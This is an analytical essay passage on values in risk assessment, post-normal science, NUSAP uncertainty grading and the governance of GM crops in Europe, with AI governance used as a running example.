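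Dioxins will look safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all malignant. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical. Douglas supports this, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were on slides of those livers.

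In Douglas's account, scientists may use values to decide how much doubt to tolerate and which error to avoid, but never as evidence that a claim is true. A wish for stricter rules, for example, does not justify identifying a tumour on a slide. This limit addresses the worry that admitting values into science lets people believe whatever suits them. It is hard to enforce, though, because an outsider cannot easily tell a cautious reading of a slide from a biased one.

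### Adding up the harm and accepting what remains

Assessors usually then combine their estimates into a total. Suppose the city's dispatchers miss 1,000 emergencies a year, 100 of them among callers who speak English as a second language. The AI system would miss 800, but 200 of those would be in that group, twice as many as before. Someone who wants to minimise the total would adopt the system, but someone who thinks a public service should not improve at the expense of one group would reject it.

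Adding up deaths also requires a judgement about how much each death counts. Slovic points out that a count of deaths treats the old and the young alike, while a measure of lost life expectancy gives more weight to the young. Neither measure distinguishes people who chose to face a danger from people who had it imposed on them.

Then someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Douglas reports that US regulators set the acceptable lifetime cancer risk from DNA-damaging chemicals at one in a million. If 300 million people were exposed at that level, about 300 would develop cancer as a result. For Mayer and Stirling, how much risk is acceptable depends on what the technology offers compared with its alternatives, so this last step depends on the earlier choice of comparison. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)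 calls their methods for judging the overall risk "underdeveloped".

### Can experts report the odds and leave the choice to others?

Many scientists would say that these decisions belong to politicians and the public, and that experts should supply only the facts. Philosophers call this the *value-free ideal*. Markus Dressel's *Inductive risk* defines it as the view that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant moral, political and other social value judgements in their scientific choices. The ideal allows values to influence which subjects scientists study and how society uses the results.

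Richard Jeffrey defended a version of this division of labour in 1956, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to claims without accepting or rejecting them. Users can then apply their own standards. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey need different levels of confidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe, so no single verdict from the laboratory would suit both. The threshold rule fits Jeffrey's proposal well, because the testers report 5% and each adviser compares it with a personal threshold.

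Rudner had anticipated this defence, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, which might also be wrong. Jeffrey's supporters can reply that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. But this reply is less convincing when scientists advise a government, because they have to express their beliefs in a form officials can use. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but gives a new argument for its conclusion in this situation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A scientist who thinks the probability is between 60% and 70% has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate the case with "likely" or to understate it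 with "more likely than not".

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, says scientists can instead weaken their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt, by giving a range, listing what is possible or stating the assumptions behind a result. He cites the IPCC's practice as a model. A toxicologist could report that dioxins have a safe dose *if* cancer-promoting chemicals work like ordinary poisons, and leave others to decide whether to rely on that assumption.

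Such advice can become too vague to use. A city learns little from a report that an AI system will miss somewhere between 0% and 40% of emergencies. Stating every assumption is also impractical, because ten choices with two reasonable options each would produce 1,024 versions of the assessment. Officials also can't allow for choices they never hear about, and Douglas argues that these include many of the important ones, such as how to read a borderline slide.

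Jeffrey and Betz seem right about the final decision, where experts can report a probability and others can judge how bad the outcomes would be. Their defence works less well for the choices that produced the probability. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several sets of policies that serve different goals. This gives the government definite options without letting advisers choose society's goals. But someone still has to decide which goals deserve a set of policies, and that choice cannot be neutral.

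### Separating assessment from management, then joining them

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, has approached the problem in two ways. Its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* responded to fears that agencies' policy preferences were distorting scientific estimates. The council recommended a clear conceptual distinction between *risk assessment*, which estimates a danger, and *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. An assessment would identify the hazard, relate the dose to the response, estimate people's exposure and describe the resulting risk before anyone considered costs or politics.

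The 1983 committee recognised that assessors often run out of data and have to choose among plausible assumptions, partly on policy grounds. It wanted agencies to publish guidelines for those choices in advance, so that nobody could change an assumption to get a convenient answer in a particular case.

In *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), the philosopher Dan Hicks argues that scientists and policymakers have used the distinction between risk assessment and risk management to keep up a "façade" that only risk managers need to think about consequences. Hicks adds that the value-free ideal defeats itself, because reasonable scientists can nearly always defend a different method or call for more data. Any well-funded group that dislikes a result can therefore find a qualified expert to dispute it, and the disagreement about values is then argued as if it were about science.

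In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council called for an "analytic-deliberative process", in which officials, scientists and the people affected would discuss which questions to study before the analysis began. They would resume the discussion as results came in and could raise new questions in response. In the city's case, second-language speakers could ask for separate error rates at the start, when the assessors could still collect the data.

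Joint discussion could worsen a danger that the earlier report addressed, because a company with many experts can dominate a meeting about assumptions as easily as it can lobby a regulator. The two approaches can be partly combined if affected groups help choose the harms and comparisons, and the data is classified by analysts who don't know whom each result would favour.

### Mapping the disagreement over GM crops

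*A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes a trial of *multicriteria mapping*, a method that makes such judgements visible. In 1998 and 1999, at the height of the British dispute over GM food, Stirling and Mayer used it to compare ways of growing oilseed rape. The food company Unilever paid for the project. Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about genetic modification, and a round table of people from opposing sides oversaw the work. The twelve participants came from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*.

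The researchers began with six options: organic farming, integrated pest management (which limits the use of pesticides), conventional intensive farming and GM crops under three different policies. Participants proposed 18 more. In individual interviews, they chose their own criteria for judging the options, 117 in all. They scored each option on each criterion under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and gave each criterion a weight. A computer combined the scores and weights into a range for each option. The researchers varied the weights to see how the rankings changed, and participants could revise their answers before finalising them.

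An invented example shows how much the ranking can depend on these choices. Suppose organic farming scores 80 for wildlife and 40 for yield, while a GM crop scores 50 for wildlife and 90 for yield. On a third criterion, farmers' independence from seed companies, organic farming scores 90 and the GM crop 40.

| Criteria and weights | Organic | GM |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife 70%, yield 30% | 68 | 62 |
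| Wildlife 50%, yield 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Wildlife, yield and independence, one third each | 70 | 60 |

The order changes twice even though the scores stay the same. In the actual study, different weights and different views of the technical uncertainties explained only part of the disagreement. Participants differed mainly over which issues to include and how to define and measure performance on them. Every participant, including those from government and industry, had some criteria that official regulation at the time did not cover.

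Organic farming tended to do best overall across the viewpoints, although participants disagreed about this, and it clearly outperformed the GM options on environmental criteria. A regulator that asked only whether a GM crop was acceptable could not have found this, because it would not have assessed organic farming. The mapping also showed some common ground. Organic farming did as well as any GM option from one biotechnology industry viewpoint, while from one anti-GM viewpoint some GM options at their best matched some non-GM options at their worst.

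These results cannot show what the British public wanted, because the twelve participants were specialists and interest-group representatives. The weighting also assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. Someone who objected to genetic modification on principle could exclude an option but couldn't express that objection as a score. A later project on the shortage of kidneys for transplant included the public, with four panels of twelve London residents working alongside experts.

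Stirling recalls several civil servants saying that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. But when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed the chance to see how the options looked from different points of view.

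## What does post-normal science propose, and what do its critics say?

Multicriteria mapping records how people score options, but someone still has to judge the evidence behind the scores. In the early 1990s Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, argued that experts should not judge the evidence alone on some policy questions. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) describes these as questions where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called the approach *post-normal science*.

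The name refers to "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within a framework that researchers share and rarely question. Such a puzzle has a solution and an agreed way to look for it. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought that many environmental problems have neither. Their main example is sea-level rise. Emissions alter the climate and the climate alters the sea, with long and variable delays, and every link in the chain is uncertain. Yet coastal cities would have to start rebuilding long before the forecasts became firm, and some residents might have to leave. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that a government would fail if it justified such sacrifices by scientific certainty, because it has none. The plan would depend on what people were willing to protect and give up.

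Such a problem combines uncertainty, and often ignorance, with ambiguity, in the strict senses these terms have in technology governance. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, says post-normal science grew out of a criticism of probabilistic risk analysis, the kind of calculation that made reactor accidents look so rare.

### Three zones

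Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram with three quarter-circle bands between two axes. The horizontal axis shows *systems uncertainties*, which grow as a problem becomes less about finding a particular fact and more about managing a complex whole. The vertical axis shows *decision stakes*, meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments of the people involved. Each band represents a way of solving problems.

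| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical: standard routines and statistics can handle it | Small, with a simple purpose | Researchers and the users of the results |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological: theories or data may be unreliable, so the work takes personal judgement | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Fellow professionals and the client |
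| Post-normal science | Epistemological or ethical: close to ignorance, or about what is right | Purposes that conflict | Everyone with a stake in the issue |

A laboratory that counts how often a speech recogniser mishears a standard set of recordings is doing applied science. Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science* uses surgeons as its example of consultancy, because they have a lot of science behind them but still have to rely on their own judgement. Disagreement is normal in this middle band. Two competent safety engineers may analyse the same plant differently, much as two architects would design different buildings for one client.

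A problem belongs in the outer, post-normal band if *either* uncertainty or stakes are high. The outer band also contains the inner ones, so a post-normal problem still needs laboratory work and professional advice. Problems can also move between bands. Governments had no conclusive evidence about lead in petrol, but debate and research eventually produced a consensus that the danger to health was unacceptable.

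### Quality instead of truth

Forecasts for such problems often come from computer models that nobody can test before the decision is due. Officials therefore have to decide before they can learn whether a forecast is true, but they can ask whether it is good enough for its intended use. Funtowicz described this standard as fitness for purpose in a 2025 talk summarised by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC, 2025).

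The same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A measurement of a poison, averaged over a town and a year, may be adequate for general regulation, but it would be poor evidence for the parents of an asthmatic child who lives where the poison peaks. Experts who never meet those parents may not notice the problem.

This is why post-normal science proposes an *extended peer community*, a wider group that includes affected people. Its members judge the quality of the knowledge used in a decision, much as referees judge papers for a scientific journal. They question official reassurances and contribute what Funtowicz and Ravetz call "extended facts", such as informal surveys, local experience and leaked documents. Sometimes they do the research themselves. Residents first noticed the pattern of symptoms that became known as Lyme disease, and laboratory scientists later found the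 bacterium that causes it. People with AIDS won a say in which treatments researchers tested and how. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that this made it harder to run trials in which some patients unknowingly received no treatment.

The Lyme disease case supports only part of the proposal. Residents supplied evidence that doctors had missed, and ordinary science then confirmed it. This is a good reason to listen to affected people, but it does not show that a community can judge the quality of knowledge that no one can test. In an interview with the International Science Council, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz doubts that anyone can do this well. He argues that researchers working on big, open problems get no feedback from the real system, so it is very hard to say anything about quality. Lay reviewers would face the same difficulty, although they could still notice that an assessment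 had left out their street or their illness.

### Grading a 5% chance of catastrophe

Funtowicz and Ravetz also designed a notation to stop officials from treating a guess as a measurement. It is called NUSAP, after its five parts, which Funtowicz sets out in an online guide. The *numeral* is the number, the *unit* is what it counts, and the *spread* is the range of error. The *assessment* is a brief judgement of how far to trust the number, such as "optimistic". The *pedigree* describes how people produced the number.

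In their 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, Funtowicz and Ravetz graded the pedigree of research from 0 to 4 on four criteria. Theory ranges from bare definitions to established theory, and data from uneducated guesses to experiments. Peer acceptance ranges from none to total. Agreement among colleagues ranges from "no opinion" through "competing schools" (2) to "all but cranks" (4).

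In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In NUSAP form, this widely quoted estimate might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 5 |
| Unit | Percentage chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no end date |
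| Spread | Very wide: depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Assessment | Personal judgement; about 15% of those invited replied, and the direction of any bias is unknown |
| Pedigree | Theory 1 (statistical processing), data 1 (educated guesses), peer acceptance 2, agreement 2 (competing schools) |

The last grade reflects a split among specialists. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, call the plausibility of AI escaping human control highly contested. The wide spread also has another cause. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers must partly reflect how the question was worded or differences between the groups.

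The 2% error rate in the earlier fraud detection example would score much better on data, because it comes from 200 counted mistakes. Printed alone, "5%" and "2%" look like the same kind of number. An official who compared the survey's 5% with a threshold of 4% would be assuming more precision than the survey has. But a poor pedigree is not a reason to dismiss the danger, because an estimate of 0.01% based on the same kind of judgement would get the same grades.

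The grades are open to dispute. In a comment on Funtowicz's guide, David Wojick, who studies the reasoning in policy debates, predicted that opponents would fight over the degree of uncertainty just as they fight over the results. That seems right, and someone could fairly give the survey a 1 for peer acceptance. Still, an argument about a stated grade on a stated scale is easier to follow than one about whether "the science" is sound.

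### Is advanced AI a post-normal problem?

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, said that AI was a post-normal problem in his 2018 Project Syndicate article *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. He cited a comparison of 19 major studies in which forecasts of the jobs that automation would destroy worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He proposed applying the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to protect health or the environment. He wanted the creators of algorithms to bear responsibility and weaker groups to have more influence.

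The diagnosis fits, but it does not lead directly to precaution as the remedy. Precaution means that a government chooses which error to avoid when the evidence is thin, which is a value judgement of the kind that inductive risk involves. It works best when people agree on what they want to protect. It helps less with a dispute about whether work is a burden or part of a good life, because each side can point to a harm it wants to prevent.

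The legal scholar Claudia Amodio develops the case further in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*. She finds a contradiction in the EU's AI Act, which recognises that AI is dynamic and unpredictable but relies on categories and certificates that assume people can know and control it. She prefers two tools from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. One helps countries judge how ready they are for AI, through a steering committee drawn from government, business, universities and civil society. The other is an ethical impact assessment that consults people whom a system might affect. Amodio sees the extended peer community in both. But a seat for civil society on a national committee is a fairly weak version of it, since the committee's members may never have dealt with the system in question.

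In *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science*, De Marchi and Funtowicz (2026) describe a stronger version, an environmental health study in which citizens and professionals worked together throughout the research. This is harder with AI because the public usually cannot inspect a company's unreleased model or its training data, whereas neighbours of a factory can take their own water samples. Amodio notes that AI companies know much more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do. She also points out that the workers who label data and moderate content know AI systems at first hand but rarely have any authority over them. These workers would be obvious members of an extended peer community.

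The companies would also be members, and they can afford to send more people. Saltelli, who uses post-normal science in his own work, has warned that powerful interests may take over the debate. He gives the example, which he credits to work with colleagues, of ethicists who were isolated in a discussion of AI ethics because industry representatives dominated it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave a similar account of the European Commission's expert group on AI, to which he belonged. By his count, four of its 52 members were ethicists. He helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group's guidelines referred only to "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result "ethics washing".

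More recent work suggests that the imbalance persists. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe the industry's economic, political and social power as unprecedented. An extended peer community does not in itself prevent this imbalance, because companies have a stake in the issue and so qualify as members. Limits on industry seats, public funding for other members and a duty to disclose test results would have to be added separately.

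### What the critics say

The diagram's axes have no units. The sociologist Steven Yearley, who studied how Sheffield residents responded to a computer model of air pollution, objected that people in a dispute also disagree about how uncertain the science is and how much is at stake. For example, a hospital's engineers might place an AI scan reader in the innermost band while its patients place it in the outermost. Kovacic and Funtowicz, in *Post-Normal Science*, call the diagram a heuristic, and the original article says that different parts of one problem can fall into different zones. This is a fair defence of the diagram as a way to start a discussion, but it also means that a regulator cannot use the diagram to show that ordinary expert review is no longer enough.

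Another weakness of the vertical axis is that it combines the size of the stakes with conflict over them. Sarewitz observes that emergencies are often easier to handle than long-running problems, since nearly everyone wants the same outcome and bad science soon becomes obvious. A city facing a flood tomorrow has enormous stakes and an urgent decision, but there may be no dispute about values, so it needs good engineers. For AI, this suggests that conflict over ends is a better reason to widen the discussion than the scale of the danger.

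Other critics doubt that the category is new or distinct. In 1997 the sociologist Peter Weingart asked whether theories of this kind were really new, tracing them to a German debate of the 1970s about whether society could steer mature sciences towards its own goals. Funtowicz and Ravetz also make the category very broad by including any major technological hazard or large-scale pollution. If nearly all contested policy science is post-normal, the label does little to distinguish one case from another.

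Funtowicz replies that he is not proposing a new paradigm, and he describes post-normal science as a development of the physicist Alvin Weinberg's "trans-science". In 1972 Weinberg used that term for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation, which would have taken an experiment on about 8 billion mice to measure. A large enough experiment could have settled that question, but not whether a town should accept the radiation. Funtowicz and Ravetz added attention to conflicts of this second kind. Sociologists had already studied such conflicts, so Weingart is largely right that the idea is not new, but that does not make it wrong.

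The theory is also vague about who takes part and how a disagreement ends. Its founders would let everyone with a stake take part, which may be workable for a polluted town. For AI that could replace most human work, that means nearly everyone alive and people not yet born. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by drawing members by lot. In 2011 the policy scholars Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe tested the theory against research on how politics and policymaking work. They questioned whether it could deliver the promised reforms, and in their title they called it "activist environmental science". John Turnpenny and colleagues reviewed the literature the same year and found people using the idea for very different ends, from curing a democratic deficit to achieving sustainability.

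Funtowicz answers that "resolution" means a process rather than a solution, and that some policy issues may have no solution. Kovacic and Funtowicz accept that old grievances and unequal influence can divide a community, and that established authorities may refuse to share power. But a government still has to decide whether to license an AI system. If there is no rule for ending the discussion, and developers are allowed to deploy systems in the meantime, delay will usually favour the developers.

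The most serious worry is that the theory could help people dismiss good evidence. If experts have no special claim to judge quality, a campaigner against vaccines can ask to be treated as a peer. Companies can also exploit doubt. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture* (Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, 2021) describes an "epistemic ladder" on which lobbyists first question the evidence, then question its legitimacy, and finally promote a worldview in which regulation itself seems undesirable. An AI company could take the first step by calling the measured bias of a hiring system "contested" when an ordinary statistical test would settle the matter.

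Kovacic and Funtowicz reject the charge of relativism. They say that a complex problem calls for several legitimate perspectives, but that this does not make every claim equally good, and they consider idealising science just as harmful as abandoning truth. Funtowicz and Ravetz had already written that they did not contest qualified experts' work in its accepted sphere. So the theory does not justify the vaccine campaigner, but it offers no firm test for telling honest doubt from strategic doubt. NUSAP could help a little if everyone had to grade their objections as well as their evidence, because a lobbyist's doubt may have a poor pedigree.

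### Judging the evidence and holding the vote

Funtowicz and Ravetz want more people to examine the evidence because they expect this to improve it, and they state that they are not arguing from a general wish for more democracy. This gives critics of risk framing an argument that even a convinced technocrat should take seriously, since technocrats also want good evidence. However, the argument supports only a wider role in examining the evidence, and does not show that the people who examine it should also make the decisions.

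Suppose that callers who speak English as a second language discover that the city tested its AI emergency line only on native speakers. They have shown that the evidence is poor and that the city should repeat the test, but this does not give them a right to decide whether the city buys the system. That right would need a separate justification, such as the council's election or the principle that people should consent to dangers that others impose on them. Sarewitz also separates improving the evidence from deciding what to do. He holds that what people want to do "needs to be politically established", and that research becomes far more useful once they have agreed on it.

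The founders of post-normal science do not always separate judging the evidence from sharing in the decision. They write that the broader communities' criteria determine which problems are set and how solutions are evaluated, which sounds like a share in the decision, and Ravetz later called the extended peer community an "essentially political" idea. But the two roles call for different members. Funtowicz and Ravetz wonder whether someone whom no evidence could move is a legitimate member of an extended peer community. Such a person would make a bad referee, but in a democracy someone who would reject superhuman AI whatever the safety tests found still has a vote.

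## What happened when genetically modified crops were governed as a risk?

From 1990, European regulators decided whether to allow each genetically modified (GM) crop based on whether it would harm people or the environment. Many citizens also wanted to know why the crops were needed and who would control them, but they had few official ways to raise these questions. The dispute can't be rerun under different rules, but a few countries wrote grounds other than harm into law, which allows some comparison.

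### What Asilomar left off the agenda

The practice of dealing with safety first predates genetically modified crops. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, to decide whether biologists could resume recombinant DNA experiments they had voluntarily paused the year before. They concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

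Critics later complained that the meeting had ignored the ethics and law of engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer (1995), who had helped to organise it, reply in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses seemed too speculative to discuss. The organisers also ruled out discussion of biological weapons. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants were worried about these weapons but argued that a 1972 treaty already covered them.

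The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within a few days. But the speculative uses became real, and when European governments wrote their first laws on GM crops fifteen years later, they again focused on safety.

### One crop at a time

The European Community's 1990 directive required a risk assessment for each GM product before anyone could release or sell it. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, traces this approach to nuclear power and farm chemicals, for which regulators had learned to list possible mishaps and estimate their probabilities. Officials considered the directive precautionary because companies had to look for hazards before anyone had evidence of harm. In Britain, the expert Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) judged the applications.

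Kearnes and colleagues interviewed ten people who had taken part in the GM dispute in early 2004 to draw lessons for nanotechnology. One was John Beringer, ACRE's former chair, who said the committee soon realised it was easy to approve a single crop. An insect-resistant oilseed rape grown on a small share of the country's land would kill few insects overall and so do little harm to birds, but if every farmer grew such crops, the effect would be enormous. "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" he asked.

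Suppose, for illustration, that each of twenty insect-resistant varieties would cover 5% of Britain's cropland and halve the number of insects there. Each variety would then reduce the total number of cropland insects by 2.5%, and a committee judging one application at a time might accept that loss twenty times. Together, the twenty varieties would cover all the cropland and halve its insects.

Beringer was also worried about plants that acquire several new genes by cross-breeding. The first applicant has one new gene to consider, but the fourth has to consider how its gene might interact with three others already in the fields. Four genes can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten genes can form 1,013. Julie Hill, an environmentalist who sat on ACRE, said the committee attached such strict conditions to field trials that nobody could learn from them what would happen on commercial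 farms.

These were weaknesses of a narrow risk assessment, and a broader one could correct them. The EU spent four years revising its directive, and the 2001 version covered wider ecological effects. But ACRE also faced objections that no estimate of harm could answer. People suspected that governments and companies had already made the decision. They expected to have less choice in the shops, disliked corporate control of food or thought the crops unnatural. Since ACRE was the only official body that assessed releases, people directed all these objections at its safety verdicts.

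Beringer believed this suited the government. He said ministers wanted a system that "relieved them of having to make decisions", and ACRE existed so that "we can be blamed". Ministers would ask whether a crop was safe, and the committee would answer that there are always risks but these seemed low enough. He still thought ACRE was the best mechanism available for doing something safely.

Campaigners also adopted the language of safety. Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, told the interviewers that "our position is about scientific risks", partly because ideas about what is natural differ between cultures. Britain's national environmental groups had no coherent campaign on GM crops until 1998, when the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and English Nature, a government agency, raised the possibility that farmland wildlife would be lost. Officials knew how to investigate that,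 and they set up the farm-scale trials. Scientists later disputed the trials' choice of comparison.

Beringer's account is somewhat credible because he defended the committee's work and had no obvious reason to side with its critics. But it is only his view of ministers' motives, and two of the researchers, Robin Grove-White and Brian Wynne, had criticised the risk framing for years. Jules Pretty, ACRE's deputy chair, defended case-by-case judgement in a comment to the Science Media Centre, saying that it is scientifically incorrect to call all GM crops good or bad. He was right about wildlife, since the farm-scale trials had given different results for different crops. But the question of whether a few companies should control the seed supply concerns all the crops together, so a committee that examines them one at a time will not consider it.

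### What people wanted to know

Between September 1998 and October 1999, researchers on the PABE project studied how people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain discuss GM crops when nobody has told them that the issue is risk (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*). They ran 55 focus groups, 11 in each country, over 70 two-hour sessions. Each group had six to eleven members, none directly involved in the controversy. In the first main round, the moderators spent half an hour on food and farming in general before mentioning GM organisms. They then introduced information in stages and ended with typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group.

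The groups raised much the same points in all five countries, although the public controversy was far more intense in some than in others. Marris and colleagues list twelve key questions. Five are about purpose and consent: why the crops are needed, who benefits, who decided to develop them, why shoppers were not properly informed, and why they had no effective choice. The other seven are about how danger is handled. Participants asked whether anyone had seriously assessed the risks and long-term effects, how decisions allowed for what nobody could know, whether regulators could stand up to large companies and enforce the rules, and who would be responsible for any harm and put it right.

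Participants did not demand zero risk. They took it for granted that science cannot foresee everything, and they distrusted institutions that denied this. They based their views mostly on how those institutions had behaved. The best-known example was BSE, or "mad cow disease", and participants thought officials' handling of it was typical.

Talk of risk can lead people to questions about values as well as push those questions aside. Policymakers who noticed that objections went beyond safety tended to call the rest "ethics", which they treated as private belief and often reduced to a religious worry about mixing species. Marris and colleagues reject that division. When participants did worry about crossing species, they went on to ask how anyone could predict the behaviour of an organism that had never existed before. Once they accepted that some effects were unforeseeable, they asked whether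 society needed the crops at all. Ignorance in this strict sense led them to ask about purpose, because people may accept unknown dangers for a purpose they value and refuse them for one they don't.

The groups were not a statistical sample, and half an hour of discussion about changes in food and farming may have encouraged complaints about modern life. The researchers had also designed the project with their own earlier study in mind. But they had expected countries to differ, so their expectations are less likely to explain the similarity they found. Like the groups, the specialists in the British multicriteria mapping study had raised issues that official regulation did not cover.

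### The "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger public discussion. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body, had recommended a debate before any decision to commercialise the crops in the farm-scale trials. An independent board with members from across the spectrum of opinion oversaw the debate, called "GM Nation?", which ran from 3 June to 18 July. The government reviewed the science and the economics separately. The official evaluators describe the debate's parts in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005).

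| Part of the debate | Size |
|---|---|
| Preparatory workshops, to learn how people understood the issue | 9 workshops of 16 to 20 people |
| Open meetings | 6 national, about 40 regional and over 600 local, with some 20,000 people in all |
| Website | Over 24,000 visitors |
| Feedback questionnaires, on paper and online | 36,553 |
| Closed discussion groups, recruited to reflect the population | 10 groups with 77 people in all, each meeting twice |

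The board concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, saw little reason to grow them soon and mistrusted both the government and the companies. It also found that attitudes hardened as people became more engaged, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. A column in The Independent reports two of the main findings: 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 84% believed the crops would interfere unacceptably with nature.

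Anyone could attend an open meeting or fill in a form, so people with strong views probably took part more often. The evaluators therefore commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people straight afterwards. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. These figures are not directly comparable with the 54%, since a person can oppose GM food now without wanting to rule out the crops for ever. But *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared answers to equivalent questions and found that the debate's respondents did not fully represent the public, much of which was ambivalent.

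The survey supported some of the board's other conclusions. Of those surveyed, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Yet 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, said the survey broadly matched the debate on public concern and the need for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004)).

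MORI's polls also show that opposition to GM food fell among the wider public, from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% in the weeks after the debate ended. Support hardly moved, while the share who neither supported nor opposed GM food rose from 25% to 39%. The board's finding that attitudes hardened can therefore apply only to people who took part in the debate, and the only before-and-after comparison covered the 77 people in the closed groups.

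The debate was a poor measure of how many people objected, but it was probably better at identifying their concerns, which can deserve an answer even if only a minority holds them.

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, had promised to listen to the public. On 9 March 2004 she told the House of Commons that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape commercially but accept the GM maize in principle, with conditions. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, she based this on advice about the effects on farmland wildlife. She acknowledged "general unease" among the public, according to European Sources Online's *GMOs* (2004), but Rowe and colleagues conclude that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. A House of Commons committee had already called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for an "absurdly tight" deadline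 and too little money, according to the summary in TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003).

No British farmer grew the maize commercially. Its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and said that the government's conditions made it uneconomic. Scientists for Global Responsibility welcomed the result in *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), and also argued that the maize trials were invalid because the EU had banned future use of the herbicide used on the conventional plots. Many participants in "GM Nation?" got the outcome they wanted, but for reasons that had little to do with what they had said.

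### A ban without a risk assessment

Other European governments were less willing to follow scientific advice. The EU authorised no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 several environment ministers declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. This *de facto* moratorium lasted until 2004. Six countries, including France, Germany and Austria, also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved.

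In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO agreement on health and plant protection lets each country choose its own level of protection, but normally requires it to base its measures on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may act provisionally while it looks for more.

In September 2006, a WTO panel criticised the moratorium on the fairly narrow ground that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. The panel was stricter about the nine national bans, finding that none rested on the kind of risk assessment the agreement requires. The governments could not use the exception for insufficient evidence either, because the EU's own scientific committees had been able to assess the same crops. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

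EU law at the time allowed national bans on approved crops only for health or environmental reasons. Governments therefore had to present their bans as safety measures, and they lost because they could not justify them on those grounds. A ban openly meant to limit the power of seed companies might have come under different trade rules, which the panel did not test. Five academics, including Wynne and Grove-White, had sent the panel a brief on the limits of risk assessment, but the panel said it did not need to take it into account.

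### Places that admitted other reasons

Norway, which is outside the EU, included criteria other than risk in its Gene Technology Act of 1993. Applicants must show that releasing a GM organism would not harm health or the environment. The authorities must also give considerable weight to whether the release would benefit society and promote sustainable development, and the Act aims to ensure that the use of such organisms is ethically justifiable. Guidance under the Act includes questions about whether the product is needed, whether a better alternative exists, and whether the product would damage existing production that ought to survive.

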